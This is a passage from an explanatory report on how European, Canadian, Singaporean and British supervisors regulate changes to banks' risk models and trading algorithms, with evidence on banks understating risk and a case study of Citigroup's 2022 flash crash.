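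Some banks asked for lighter treatment of routine recalibration and warned that the rules might deter them from using machine learning. The EBA refused because the main law requires notice of all changes. It also disputed the need for frequent updates, arguing that credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change quickly. In its view, a model's parameters should generally be stable, and a bank that keeps updating them should analyse why, though a break in economic conditions could justify an update. This argument is reasonable for a model that estimates long-run default rates, but it would not suit fraud detection.

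The lender could retrain one version every quarter for loan decisions and another once a year for capital. But the law also requires ratings used for capital to play an essential role in credit decisions, so the lender would have to justify any large gap between the two versions.

### Machine learning in the ECB's guide

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and explains in a guide how it interprets the rules on internal models. The July 2025 revision (ECB, 2025) added a section on machine learning, which the industry had asked for. The ECB expects a bank to be able to explain such a model, and the model's performance must justify its complexity. *Guide to internal models EGIM*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists robust documentation, better data governance and clearer responsibilities among the revision's wider changes.

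If decision trees predicted defaults slightly better than the nine-input formula, the car lender would need to show that the improvement justified using a model that its credit staff and validators found harder to question. The improvement should also hold up in an out-of-time test.

The EBA's draft would make part of this distinction binding. It separates simple linear models, simple non-linear models and more complex ones such as neural networks. A bank would need approval to switch between these types, whatever the effect on capital. A bank that already had approval for a neural network could refit it under the ordinary rules on data and thresholds. The supervisor would therefore examine the first move to a complex model more closely than later versions.

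The guide is not law, and PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) reports that the ECB has expressly called its expectations non-binding. American regulators have said similar things about their guidance, but a European bank that ignores the guide must still comply with the regulation on which it is based. The ECB updated the guide again in June 2026, and Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* describes the update as a one-off removal of material on another subject.

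### What inspectors found in approved models

The ECB's targeted review of internal models, which ran from 2016 to 2021, is the best evidence of what a supervisor finds when it examines banks' files. The ECB wanted to know whether differences in banks' risk-weighted assets came from their loans or their models. It first examined general matters such as governance and validation, then sent teams to inspect selected models for credit risk, market risk and the risk that trading partners default. The teams used common inspection methods so that banks in different countries would face the same questions.

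According to the ECB's project report of April 2021, the teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,800 shortcomings that the banks had to fix. The resulting decisions raised risk-weighted assets under the investigated models by about 12%, or €275 billion.

Banks already had permission to use these models and had been legally required for years to document and validate them. The average of 29 findings per investigation suggests that permission had been a poor guarantee of quality. The 12% figure is a weaker measure of how far banks had understated risk, because it includes extra requirements that the ECB imposed until a bank fixed a fault. The ECB also chose which models to inspect, so the figure may not apply to models it didn't inspect.

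The review does show the value of access, because inspectors could compare the written account with the data and the running system.

### Whether banks understated risk on purpose

Errors could in principle go in either direction. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks' errors tended to save them capital. They used loan-level data from Germany, where banks began to move to their own models in 2007, one loan portfolio at a time. While a portfolio waited its turn, the bank already had default estimates for its borrowers, but these did not affect its capital. The economists could therefore compare estimates that affected a bank's capital with estimates by the same bank that did not.

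The default estimates used to set capital requirements were lower, but the loans they covered defaulted more often. In a 2016 working-paper version, the economists found that these estimates were between 0.5 and 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based approach also had higher losses, despite their lower risk weights.

That gap is large for a company loan. Under the formula of the time, a loan with a default probability of 2%, a 45% loss on default and a maturity of two and a half years had a risk weight of about 115%. If the bank estimated the default probability at 1%, the weight was about 92%, and the bank needed a fifth less capital.

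Two further results suggest that the understatement reflected strategy as well as error. It was greater at banks that had more to gain from it. Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests that they recognised the extra risk but left it out of their capital calculations.

The financial crisis, which the data cover, doesn't explain the result well. A model built on long-run averages would predict too few defaults in a crisis, but the crisis also affected the portfolios still waiting to move. A better objection is that banks did not move their portfolios in random order, so those that moved first may have differed in ways that are hard to measure. The models were also an early generation in one country, from before the ECB took over supervision of large banks in 2014.

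Other studies with different designs reached similar conclusions. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared several American banks' risk estimates for the same shared loans and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Because the banks were assessing the same loans, differences between their portfolios can't explain the gap. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that reported risk fell after supervisors approved the banks' models, especially at weakly capitalised banks.

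Documentation may have failed to prevent this because a model depends on dozens of choices that a bank can honestly defend. The car lender might leave out a bad year because its computer system changed, define default a little more narrowly, and merge two groups of borrowers. It could write down a sound reason for each choice and still end up with too low an estimate. A record of the rejected versions would let a supervisor see whether the bank nearly always chose the version that needed less capital. Comparing predictions with later defaults is a more direct test, but it takes years to give a clear answer.

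EU lawmakers have since added a limit that does not depend on the quality of records. Once fully phased in, the "output floor" will prevent a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reports that risk charges will rise by 8% on average under the full rules by 2033. The floor weakens the incentive to understate risk, but only for banks close enough to it to be affected.

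### Faster approval since October 2026

Since 1 October 2026 the ECB has let banks start using a material change to a model soon after they submit a complete application. The ECB (2026) announced in March that a bank could do this if its internal control function credibly confirmed that the new model met the rules and was ready for use. An application no longer leads automatically to an on-site investigation. The ECB carried out 74 such investigations in 2025, more than 90% of them because a bank had asked for a first approval or a material change.

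This gives a bank's validators more responsibility, and the German evidence is a reason to worry about that. The ECB's main safeguard limits what the bank can gain before an inspection. Until investigators have examined the new model on site, its risk weights cannot fall below 98% of their current level. If a bank extends a model to new loans, the risk weights cannot fall at all. The ECB can still make a bank wait in "sensitive cases", but KPMG notes that the ECB has not clearly defined that term. KPMG also warns that a later inspection could force a bank to reverse a change it has already made.

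The 98% floor seems well designed because it lets a bank repair a faulty model quickly while removing most of the reward for understating risk, but it applies only to changes that need approval. If the car lender's refit lowered p from 4% to 2% and cut risk-weighted assets by 11%, the change would fall below the 15% threshold and might need only two months' notice. Unless the supervisor objected, the bank could take the whole reduction at once, whereas a bank making a material change could take only 2% before an inspection. The EBA's draft would require only notice for more changes, so supervisors would have good reason to watch for reductions just under 15%.

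## Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom: expectations for models that keep changing

The EU's capital rules treat each change to a model as an event that a bank can classify, date and report. That is hard to do if the model retrains itself every night. Supervisors in Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom have written expectations that reach such models:

- The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, published its final guideline on models in 2025.
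- MAS, Singapore's central bank, issued its AI guidelines in October 2026.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles in 2023.

All three are guidance, so none binds a bank as the EU regulation does.

### Why nightly updates are hard to regulate

Suppose the invented car lender also has a model that flags applications likely to be fraudulent and refits itself every night on the latest confirmed cases.

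A supervisor could treat every refit as a new model that needs validation. If one validation took ten working days, a year of daily refits would need 3,650 working days, or about 17 full-time validators for a single model. The validators would always be behind, because the model would refit itself another 14 times while they examined one version. In practice, the lender would have to stop updating the model and accept more fraud.

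A supervisor could instead exempt updates as long as the model's structure stays the same. If the model were updated daily, then after a year the validation report would describe version 1 while version 366 was screening applicants. This matters even if each update is small. Suppose the model first flags 4% of applications, and each month's updates cut that figure by 3% of its current value. After twelve months it flags only 2.8%, a fall of almost a third.

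The fall might be correct if fraud has declined. But the model might also be learning to miss fraud. If a fraudster gets past it and stops paying, the lender may record an ordinary default, and the next refit then treats that application as honest. Finding out which explanation is right takes an investigation, which this rule doesn't require.

In *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to the banks it had consulted, the PRA told them to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

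### Approving the updating procedure in advance

A bank can avoid both problems by validating the updating procedure itself. Reviewers examine the method that will produce versions 2 to 366, set limits on it, and let the model update freely within them. For the fraud model, the approval might specify:

- what may change (the parameters) and what may not (the inputs, the type of model and the score at which it flags an application)
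- which data may enter a refit, and what checks the data must pass first
- the tests that each version must pass before it goes live, on cases left out of the refit
- how far a version may move from the last one that people validated
- what happens after a failed test, for example that the old version stays in place and staff get an alert
- what the system saves every night, including the parameters, the test results and the time of the switch
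- the date on which the approval expires

The limit on movement only works if the lender measures it from the last validated version. Suppose the lender allows the share of flagged applications to move by up to 10%, and the share falls by 3% each month. Measured from the validated version, the share has fallen by 8.7% after three months and 11.5% after four, so updating stops in the fourth month and a person looks at the model. If the lender compared each month only with the month before, it would see a 3% change every time and never reach the limit.

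American medical-device law has allowed a formal version of this since 2022. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to a device, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In finance, the three supervisors leave each bank to approve its own procedure, which examiners may review later.

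Advance approval has its own weaknesses. Limits on averages can miss large changes, because the model could flag the same number of people every month but not the same people. The lender should therefore also count the applicants whose result would have changed. Automatic tests catch only the faults that somebody anticipated. If the lender records missed fraud as ordinary default, the test cases contain the same error as the training data, so the model can pass every test while getting worse.

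### Canada: the bank defines a material change

OSFI's approach allows advance approval but does not require it. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, a change to a model's algorithms or parameters should prompt a review. Read literally, this covers every nightly refit, but the depth of the review depends on the model's risk rating. Banks also have to define which modifications are material and have processes for "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model changes its own parameters.

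During the consultation, banks asked how they could get approval for each modification of a model that keeps changing. In OSFI's covering letter, also titled *Guideline E-23*, Munipalle replied that they should set internal criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. OSFI also stopped distinguishing "new" models from others, and it removed its description of a model's life as a circle after banks objected that this made no allowance for models that recalibrate while in use.

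How well this works depends heavily on the criteria the lender chooses. It could count any movement of 10% from the last validated version, which would work reasonably well, or only a new type of model, which would exempt every refit. OSFI expects reviewers to be independent of the developers, and these reviewers could object to a lax definition, but the guideline sets no minimum.

OSFI is more specific about records. It expects banks to document:

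- where the development data came from, and how staff created, accessed and maintained them
- how to set up and run the model
- the model's assumptions, method and limitations
- the tests that developers performed
- which experts contributed their judgement, and how this affected the output

Banks told OSFI that tracing data across their many systems would be difficult. Munipalle kept the expectation but said the rigour could vary with the model's risk rating and the importance of the data.

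Banks also need criteria for choosing between models, although OSFI does not explicitly ask them to keep the rejected candidates.

For every model whose risk is more than negligible, OSFI expects the inventory to include the version, the date it went into production, the reviewer, the approver, the data sources and the approved uses. The American list of 2011 had no entry for the version. Recording it helps a court or an examiner connect a decision to a model, but an inventory usually describes models as they are now. If a lender overwrites the version number every night, it loses the history that an investigator would need.

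OSFI expects banks to keep a retired model and its documents for a set period, as a benchmark or a fallback. It doesn't say whether a version counts as retired when the next refit replaces it. If replaced versions don't count, a lender that refits its model daily could meet the expectation and still delete 365 versions a year.

### The United Kingdom: small changes have to be added up

The PRA's statement *SS1/23* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital with their own models. Within those firms, it covers all models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology" and whether the firm built or bought them. Each firm must also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

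The PRA's draft had a separate passage on models that recalibrate dynamically. Some firms objected that automatically recalculating the performance tests would take a lot of computing power and might be impractical for trading algorithms and pricing models. The PRA then merged the passage into its general expectations on model changes, but kept the point about changes accumulating. KPMG (2023) says the PRA expects firms to assess the sum of the changes over a sufficiently long period.

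This deals with the right problem, but firms have to decide what "sufficiently long" means. The lender's fraud model would show a fall of 3% over one month, which is easy to dismiss, and 31% over a year, when the harm might already have happened. Measuring the total change from a fixed starting point every month would avoid that choice.

The PRA sets a stricter standard for documentation than American regulators ever did. An independent expert should be able to understand the model and replicate its parameter estimates and results, whereas in 2011 the American regulators asked only for enough documentation to understand the model. Replication requires the data and the code, so a firm has to keep both to meet the PRA's standard. Keeping the data for a model that is refitted every night takes less storage than one might expect, because each night's data mostly repeat the previous night's. The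 lender can store one full copy, then only the dated additions and corrections, and rebuild the data for any version from those.

### Singapore: the controls on changes come last

The Singapore guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that institutions should meet the first part from 7 October 2027 and the second by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the first part covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the life cycle of an AI system.

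The life-cycle controls matter most for training records. *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, Rahmat Lim's summary of the November 2025 draft, lists data management, evaluation and testing, monitoring, and change management among them. Institutions would apply these controls according to their relevance and the AI's level of risk. MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months, but the final timetable gives institutions 24 months for the life-cycle controls.

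MAS based the guidelines partly on its 2024 review of banks, which found that some allowed automatic updates but restricted what could change. Some banks were therefore using something like advance approval before the guidelines existed. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook with case studies that gives institutions more practical detail. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped develop it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Firms probably know best which controls are workable, though they also have an interest in keeping them cheap.

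The main differences between the three countries are:

| | Canada | Singapore | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | From 1 May 2027 | From October 2027, with life-cycle controls by October 2028 | Since 17 May 2024 |
| Firms | All federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies | All financial institutions | Firms with permission to use their own capital models |
| Methods | All models, with full controls only where risk is more than negligible | All AI | All models that inform business decisions |
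| Models that update themselves | The firm sets criteria for a material change | Change management in proportion to risk | The firm checks whether small changes add up to a material one |

### When the vendor makes the changes

A bank can limit its own refits but has much less control over a model that a vendor updates. Banks asked OSFI for a grace period to validate vendor updates after they went live. Munipalle refused, although banks may still have an exceptions policy that lets them use a model for limited purposes before validation is complete. Banks also asked what to do about vendors that would not share enough documentation. OSFI made no allowance for this and left each bank to obtain what it needed.

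The PRA was more accommodating than OSFI. It accepted that vendors' documents would be less detailed than a bank's own and that vendors have no duty to reveal proprietary information, as long as the bank has enough information to validate its own use of the model. The PRA's position is more realistic, since a supervisor of banks can't order a software company to disclose its records, but OSFI's refusal may give banks a stronger argument in contract negotiations.

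Neither position fully solves the problem of silent updates. A bank could ask the vendor for a fixed version and advance notice of any change, and run its own tests on each new release. If the vendor refuses, the bank can repeat the same tests every day and look for changes in the answers. That would reveal a change in behaviour, but not what the vendor had changed or why.

A bank might also buy customer-service software from a vendor whose product runs on another company's language model. OSFI made no specific provision for this arrangement, but said that a review should include other models that feed into the product.

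### Evidence on compliance

Neither Canada's nor Singapore's expectations have taken effect, so there is no record of compliance to judge. Canadian banks asked for three years to prepare instead of the twelve months first proposed, and got less than two years. According to Munipalle, many had already begun the work.

British firms have had the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) for two and a half years. Under the principles, firms assess themselves at the start and then every year, and prepare plans to fix any gaps. The PRA said it would examine a sample of firms in the first year. Firms do not normally publish their self-assessments, so outsiders can't count how many reported an incomplete model inventory or untested updates.

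Since 16 April 2026, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) has directed firms with approved capital models to judge their stress-test models against the principles in SS1/23 too. But the PRA (2026) states that meeting these expectations is not a condition for approving a capital model. A British bank with poor records of its fraud model therefore faces questions from its supervisor rather than losing a permission.

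In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, surveyed 118 firms about AI. Three-quarters already used it, and a third of all uses came from outside suppliers. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% reported a partial understanding. The survey did not test compliance with SS1/23, and firms' use of AI has changed a lot since, but it gives some idea of how ready firms were. A firm that only partly understands a model will struggle to choose sensible limits for its updates.

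### Whether to include generative AI

American regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their 2026 guidance, while Singapore's MAS explicitly included both. Canada's OSFI and the UK's PRA did not write separate rules for generative AI, but their definitions of a model are broad enough to cover much of it. The PRA counted methods with qualitative output as models to include systems that recommend products to customers. Some firms had pointed out that this went further than the American definition at the time.

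The argument for a broad scope is that harm depends on what a bank uses a model for. A chatbot that gives a borrower wrong information about her car loan can hurt her as much as a faulty credit score. A broad definition also avoids disputes about whether a product is covered. Banks asked OSFI whether they could exempt low-risk uses, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. Munipalle gave no blanket exemption but left banks to set the risk rating according to the use, and most of the controls need not apply to a model with negligible risk.

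The argument for excluding generative AI is that the usual validation methods suit it poorly. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but it has no single correct answer against which to check a summary of a complaint. Banks also often lack details of a language model's training data. If supervisors apply the old expectations, banks may produce long documents with little information about the risk, or give up useful tools. Controls written too early could also soon be out of date.

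MAS has partly accepted this last point. It has already included AI agents, and Tan reports that it will consult in 2027 on what further guidance they need. Including them first seems better, because a bank can start listing its AI agents and naming the people responsible for them before anyone has agreed on how to test them. The American choice leaves even those simple steps to each bank. From May 2027, an American bank with a branch in Toronto might have to list a chatbot in its Canadian inventory, with its version and approver, while the American guidance on models would not cover the same chatbot in New York.

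## European and British rules on trading algorithms

In the EU and the United Kingdom, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to show who changed its trading software, when, and who approved the change. This duty is legally binding, unlike the guidance on banks' models in Canada, Singapore and Britain. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), better known as RTS 6, sets out the details. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, and both have applied since January 2018.

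Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The British version is still almost identical to the European Commission's text, and an amendment of October 2025 mainly replaced references to EU law in the article on yearly reviews. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces RTS 6, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has parallel rules for the banks and large investment firms it supervises. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes an FCA proposal to move the related standard for trading venues into the FCA's rulebook, but RTS 6 is not among the standards listed for transfer.

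Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets at least one feature of an order, such as its price, timing or size, with little or no human intervention. Software that only passes orders to an exchange does not count.

A trading algorithm can send thousands of wrong orders in a minute and move prices for everyone else in the market, while a bad car-loan model loses its lender money over months. RTS 6 therefore deals mostly with preventing, detecting and stopping bad orders, and only a small part of it covers record-keeping.

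### One algorithm under RTS 6

Suppose a firm trades shares with its own money. A model trained on past prices predicts each share's price ten seconds ahead, and an algorithm uses the prediction to set the price and size of the firm's orders. The firm retrains the model every week.

Before an algorithm places its first order, the firm needs a clear method for developing and testing it. The method must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the exchange's rules and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm has to run most of these tests away from its live systems. It also has to run conformance tests, which check that the algorithm communicates properly with each exchange. Then a person designated by senior management authorises the launch.

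The firm must set limits in advance on how many companies' shares the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds, and how many exchanges it uses. For example, the firm might at first limit the algorithm to five companies' shares, one exchange and orders of at most €50,000.

Once the algorithm is live, automatic controls must block orders with extreme prices or sizes. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel every outstanding order at once. For this "kill functionality", the firm must know which algorithm and trader were responsible for each order, information that is also useful to investigators later.

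Under Article 11, someone designated by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made. The larger the change, the deeper the review must be. The firm must also have procedures for telling traders, compliance staff and risk managers when a system's functions change. A substantial update to the algorithm needs a new authorisation.

Every year, under Article 9, the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, its approval process and its compliance with the law. Risk managers write the validation report, internal auditors check it where the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any faults identified in the report. As part of the assessment, it tests whether its systems could handle twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months.

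Unlike in bank lending, validation here mainly tests whether the algorithm could disrupt a market. A firm with poor price predictions will lose money, but it can still comply if it trades in an orderly way.

### What the change record leaves out

Article 5(7) requires the firm to keep records of any material change to its trading software, so that it can determine:

- when the change was made
- who made it
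- who approved it
- the nature of the change

Article 5(7) is a good minimum. It is short enough for a firm to follow every time, and it separates the person who made a change from the person who approved it. The EU's capital rules also require banks to document major changes, but they are less explicit about naming people.

Its weakness is the word "software". When the invented firm retrains its model, the code usually stays the same and training produces a new file of parameters, so the firm could argue that it has changed the model but not the software. RTS 6 also does not define a material change, so the firm could argue that a weekly refit is too small to count.

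Even if the firm records every refit, each record can contain very little. An entry might read "Friday 6 March 2026, 18:40, weekly retraining of price model", followed by the names of the developer and the approver. That covers all four items, but an investigator couldn't learn from it which days' prices the firm used, whether staff excluded a day when the data feed failed, which other versions they tried, or what the old parameters were. RTS 6 does not expressly require the firm to keep files that would show this. Nor does it expressly require the firm to keep old source code, which an American regulator once proposed requiring.

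Two other duties fill part of this gap. Under MiFID II, a regulator can require a firm to describe its trading strategies, trading limits, main controls and tests, and can ask for further information at any time. In Britain, the firm must supply the description within 14 days and keep the records it needs to do so, according to the FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018). However, a regulator can't obtain last year's parameters if the firm has deleted them.

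High-frequency firms, which use very fast systems to send large numbers of orders without a person deciding on each one, must also keep accurate, time-ordered records of their quotes and all their orders, including cancellations. RTS 6 sets the format and requires firms to keep the records for five years. The records are detailed enough that if the invented firm placed and cancelled 9,000 orders in one minute, an investigator could see every one. To find out why the algorithm did this, the investigator would also need the version of the model that was running and the market data it received.

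### ESMA on retraining and AI

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national market regulators. On 26 February 2026 it published guidance for them, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing is non-binding, and a regulator that departs from it does not have to explain why. Firms may use it to check their own compliance.

ESMA first tries to define what firms must test. It defines an algorithm as any set of computer instructions that automatically sets at least one feature of an order. A strategy is the decision logic that one or more algorithms carry out to pursue a trading objective, such as arbitrage. It must produce observable trading behaviour, and supervisors must be able to distinguish it from other strategies.

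These definitions matter because a firm can draw the boundaries to suit itself. Almost any change looks small if the firm treats all its trading as one strategy, and nobody can review its strategies properly if it claims to have thousands. ESMA also includes machine learning that influences an order's features without placing the order. The invented firm therefore could not easily argue that its price model falls outside the rules because it only makes forecasts.

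ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. It states that firms must timestamp, approve and record all such changes. It also says it would be good practice to consider retesting after certain changes, including new order types, new markets, different risk limits, a replacement data feed, and "retraining or modifying machine learning components".

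This makes it much harder to claim that retraining doesn't count because the code stayed the same. But the briefing doesn't add to what the record must contain, and the word "consider" leaves the firm some discretion. The definition is also very broad, since a firm retrains a model to change its behaviour. The invented firm would have 52 material changes a year. ESMA does not say whether the firm could have its updating procedure approved in advance instead.

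ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, as the PRA told British banks in 2023. Suppose the invented firm treats a change as material only if it moves the average order size by at least 5%. The average starts at €20,000, and each of ten recalibrations raises it by 2%. Then:

€20,000 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ €24,380

The average order is now about 22% larger, although no single recalibration came near the threshold. The increase would have passed 5% at the third recalibration if it had been measured from the last tested version, which is how the limit on the car lender's fraud model works.

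The example assumes that every change goes in the same direction. If five of the ten had lowered the average by 2%, the average would have ended almost where it began. But steady drift is plausible in a calm year, when each new batch of data may make larger orders look safe. The firm would then enter the next market panic with orders a fifth larger than any it had tested. An average can also hide a change that appears only on volatile days, so a better check would run the last tested version and the new one on the same recorded market data, including some volatile days. The firm needs the old parameters to do this, and Article 5(7) does not clearly require it to keep them.

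ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but it points to two existing duties that apply. Firms must assess themselves every year, and ESMA says national regulators should assess how firms take AI into account when they do. Compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, so ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, though its list of high-risk uses is subject to yearly review.

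ESMA's reasoning here is unconvincing, because a compliance officer can understand in general how a neural network sets prices without being able to explain a particular order. The yearly self-assessment is probably more useful, because ESMA wants firms to state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6. A firm that retrains models would then have to write down how it applies Article 5(7) to them.

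The briefing is stricter about algorithms that a firm buys. The firm remains fully responsible for them, and its contract should give it access to data, test documents and records, and let it stop the algorithm without the vendor's consent. This is closer to the Canadian position on vendor models than to the PRA's, which is more accommodating.

### What reviews of firms found

Trading firms seem to have been better at installing controls than at documenting their work. The FCA's 2018 report drew on several reviews it had carried out before MiFID II took effect. All the firms had controls in the main areas that RTS 6 covers, although some were crude. But the FCA often found poorly documented processes and decisions, and firms then struggled to show that their approval procedures were sound. They also struggled to show what counted as a material change.

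Some firms did much better, and the FCA praised them for recording the theory behind an algorithm, its main assumptions, its calculations, and the types of input data they used and how they used them. This documentation is closer to a training record than anything in Article 5(7). The FCA also wrote that a consistent development and testing process was particularly important for firms using machine learning.

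Seven years later, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read their latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, requested data, and met the firms to discuss some areas in more detail. The self-assessments had improved since 2018, and most firms now had a clear and consistent definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, which is a sensible check because each firm writes its own definition.

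All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, the automatic limits that stop a bad order before it reaches the market. The weaknesses were again mostly in the paperwork:

- Some firms had out-of-date policies, or had not documented what they meant by a material change.
- Some tested their algorithms without a formal written policy for doing so.
- Poorly defined conformance testing sometimes led to poor records of the tests.
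- Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and in some cases did not understand well how the vendor had developed the product.

The review covers only ten firms, and the FCA mostly writes "some" or "many" instead of giving numbers. The published findings do not mention retraining or training data, so they can't show whether trading firms keep good records of either.

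The follow-up was fairly light. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback, and its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, says that the FCA used attestations with two firms. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms to the regulator that it has done or will do certain work. By September 2025 the FCA had made no further data requests.

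ESMA and the national regulators ran a separate exercise on pre-trade controls in 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but that the way they implemented and governed them often differed and was "not always robust". This result is less reassuring than the FCA's, possibly because the FCA looked at specialist firms while ESMA's exercise covered investment firms more broadly. In 2018 the FCA had found that some senior managers at non-specialist firms knew too little about their firms' algorithmic trading.

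### The flash crash of 2 May 2022

ESMA's exercise followed a sudden fall in Nordic and other European share prices two years earlier. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the American bank's London trading firm, describes the cause almost minute by minute.

A Citigroup trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The tool that normally helped to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

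A price feed was also down, so the field the trader used to check the order's value defaulted to a price of minus one. It displayed minus 58 million, which looked like the expected figure. The system then produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed most of them without scrolling down, which the system allowed.

According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the other $189 billion (the PRA says $196 billion) went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. Further controls suspended most of the resulting orders. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

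Fortune (2022) reported that European shares had lost €300 billion at the worst point. Prices recovered much of the fall during the day, but the main Swedish index closed 1.9% down. The PRA says only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's orders.

The selling algorithm worked as designed and nobody had retrained it, so the case is weak evidence about training records. It does provide good evidence about how records relate to controls, because the PRA also examined four years of earlier changes, audits and incidents at the firm.

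### Failures of records and failures of controls

The main failure was that Citigroup's London desk had no absolute limit on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one for about nine years. Such a limit would have stopped the whole order, while even a perfect record of every software change would not have.

Other events in the notice are harder to classify:

| Event | What Citigroup had on record | What went wrong |
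|---|---|---|
| In March 2020, staff raised the price move that would suspend an order from 5% to 15% | The date, the desk responsible and the reason, which was volatility during the pandemic | Nobody reviewed the higher limit until after the crash |
| From January 2020 to February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to a limit in a system for quoting prices | Apparently enough to count the changes | Traders lacked the required approval and did not know they needed it |
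| In January 2021, technology staff switched off a check that duplicated another one | The request for the change | A bug switched off other checks too, and in May the system sent over a million unwanted orders |
| In 2021, the firm reviewed its list of trading controls | An inventory that gave one limit incorrectly and omitted some others | The record itself was wrong |

The first three would have been visible in a record like the one Article 5(7) requires. The pandemic entry could have contained all four items and still not helped, because a record of a temporary change needs an expiry date and someone to act on it. The PRA found that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the selling on 2 May. For the unapproved changes, a blank "approved by" field would have shown the problem to anyone who looked. The record of the faulty software change could have accurately and completely described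 what staff intended but been wrong about what the change did. Only a test of the whole system could have shown that error, and Citigroup tested its systems one at a time.

When records are missing, it is sometimes impossible to tell whether a firm tested inadequately or lost the evidence of its tests. In September 2021, for example, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that testing teams could not show that they had adequately tested material changes.

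Citigroup had received written warnings before the crash. In August 2020 its auditors reported that managers in its European share-trading business did not monitor traders who overrode warnings, and that this could lead to erroneous orders and market disruption. In the same month the PRA wrote to firms, including Citigroup, about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup replied in March 2021 that it had weaknesses on all 11 of the PRA's points, and listed 59 actions to fix them. The PRA sent further criticism in November 2021 and in January 2022, three months before the crash.

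The PRA accepts that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its own auditors and compliance staff had found, and none of the earlier warnings in the notice specifically names the missing basket limit. Still, a supervisor with confidential access and several years of documents did not get the weaknesses fixed in time. A better inventory might have helped more than another warning letter, because a side-by-side list of the controls on Citigroup's London and New York desks could have shown that London lacked the most important one.

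The penalties were for control failures. The PRA fined the London firm £33.9 million, in what the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) describes as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA's fine of £27.8 million brought the British total to about £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling, according to the Bank of England. BaFin fined the bank's German firm almost €13 million for lacking effective trading limits and protection against erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German firm had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London, but Banking Dive reports that it remained responsible for having a system that could detect manual errors.

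Neither the PRA nor BaFin based its fine on a breach of the duty to record software changes. The PRA relied on general rules about care, risk management and organisation, and on specific rules about limits, testing and monitoring. In its notice, it cited the unapproved changes and the faulty inventory as evidence that Citigroup managed its controls badly.

ESMA's 2026 briefing addresses several of these faults. It recommends that traders be unable to override the absolute limits, and that risk and compliance staff take part in any revision of them. It also recommends that firms document the reasons for each limit with figures, count how often the limit blocks an order, and review it regularly. A firm could follow this advice and still keep fuller records of why it chose its order limits than of how it trained its trading model.

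## Regulation AT: the American proposal to keep trading source code

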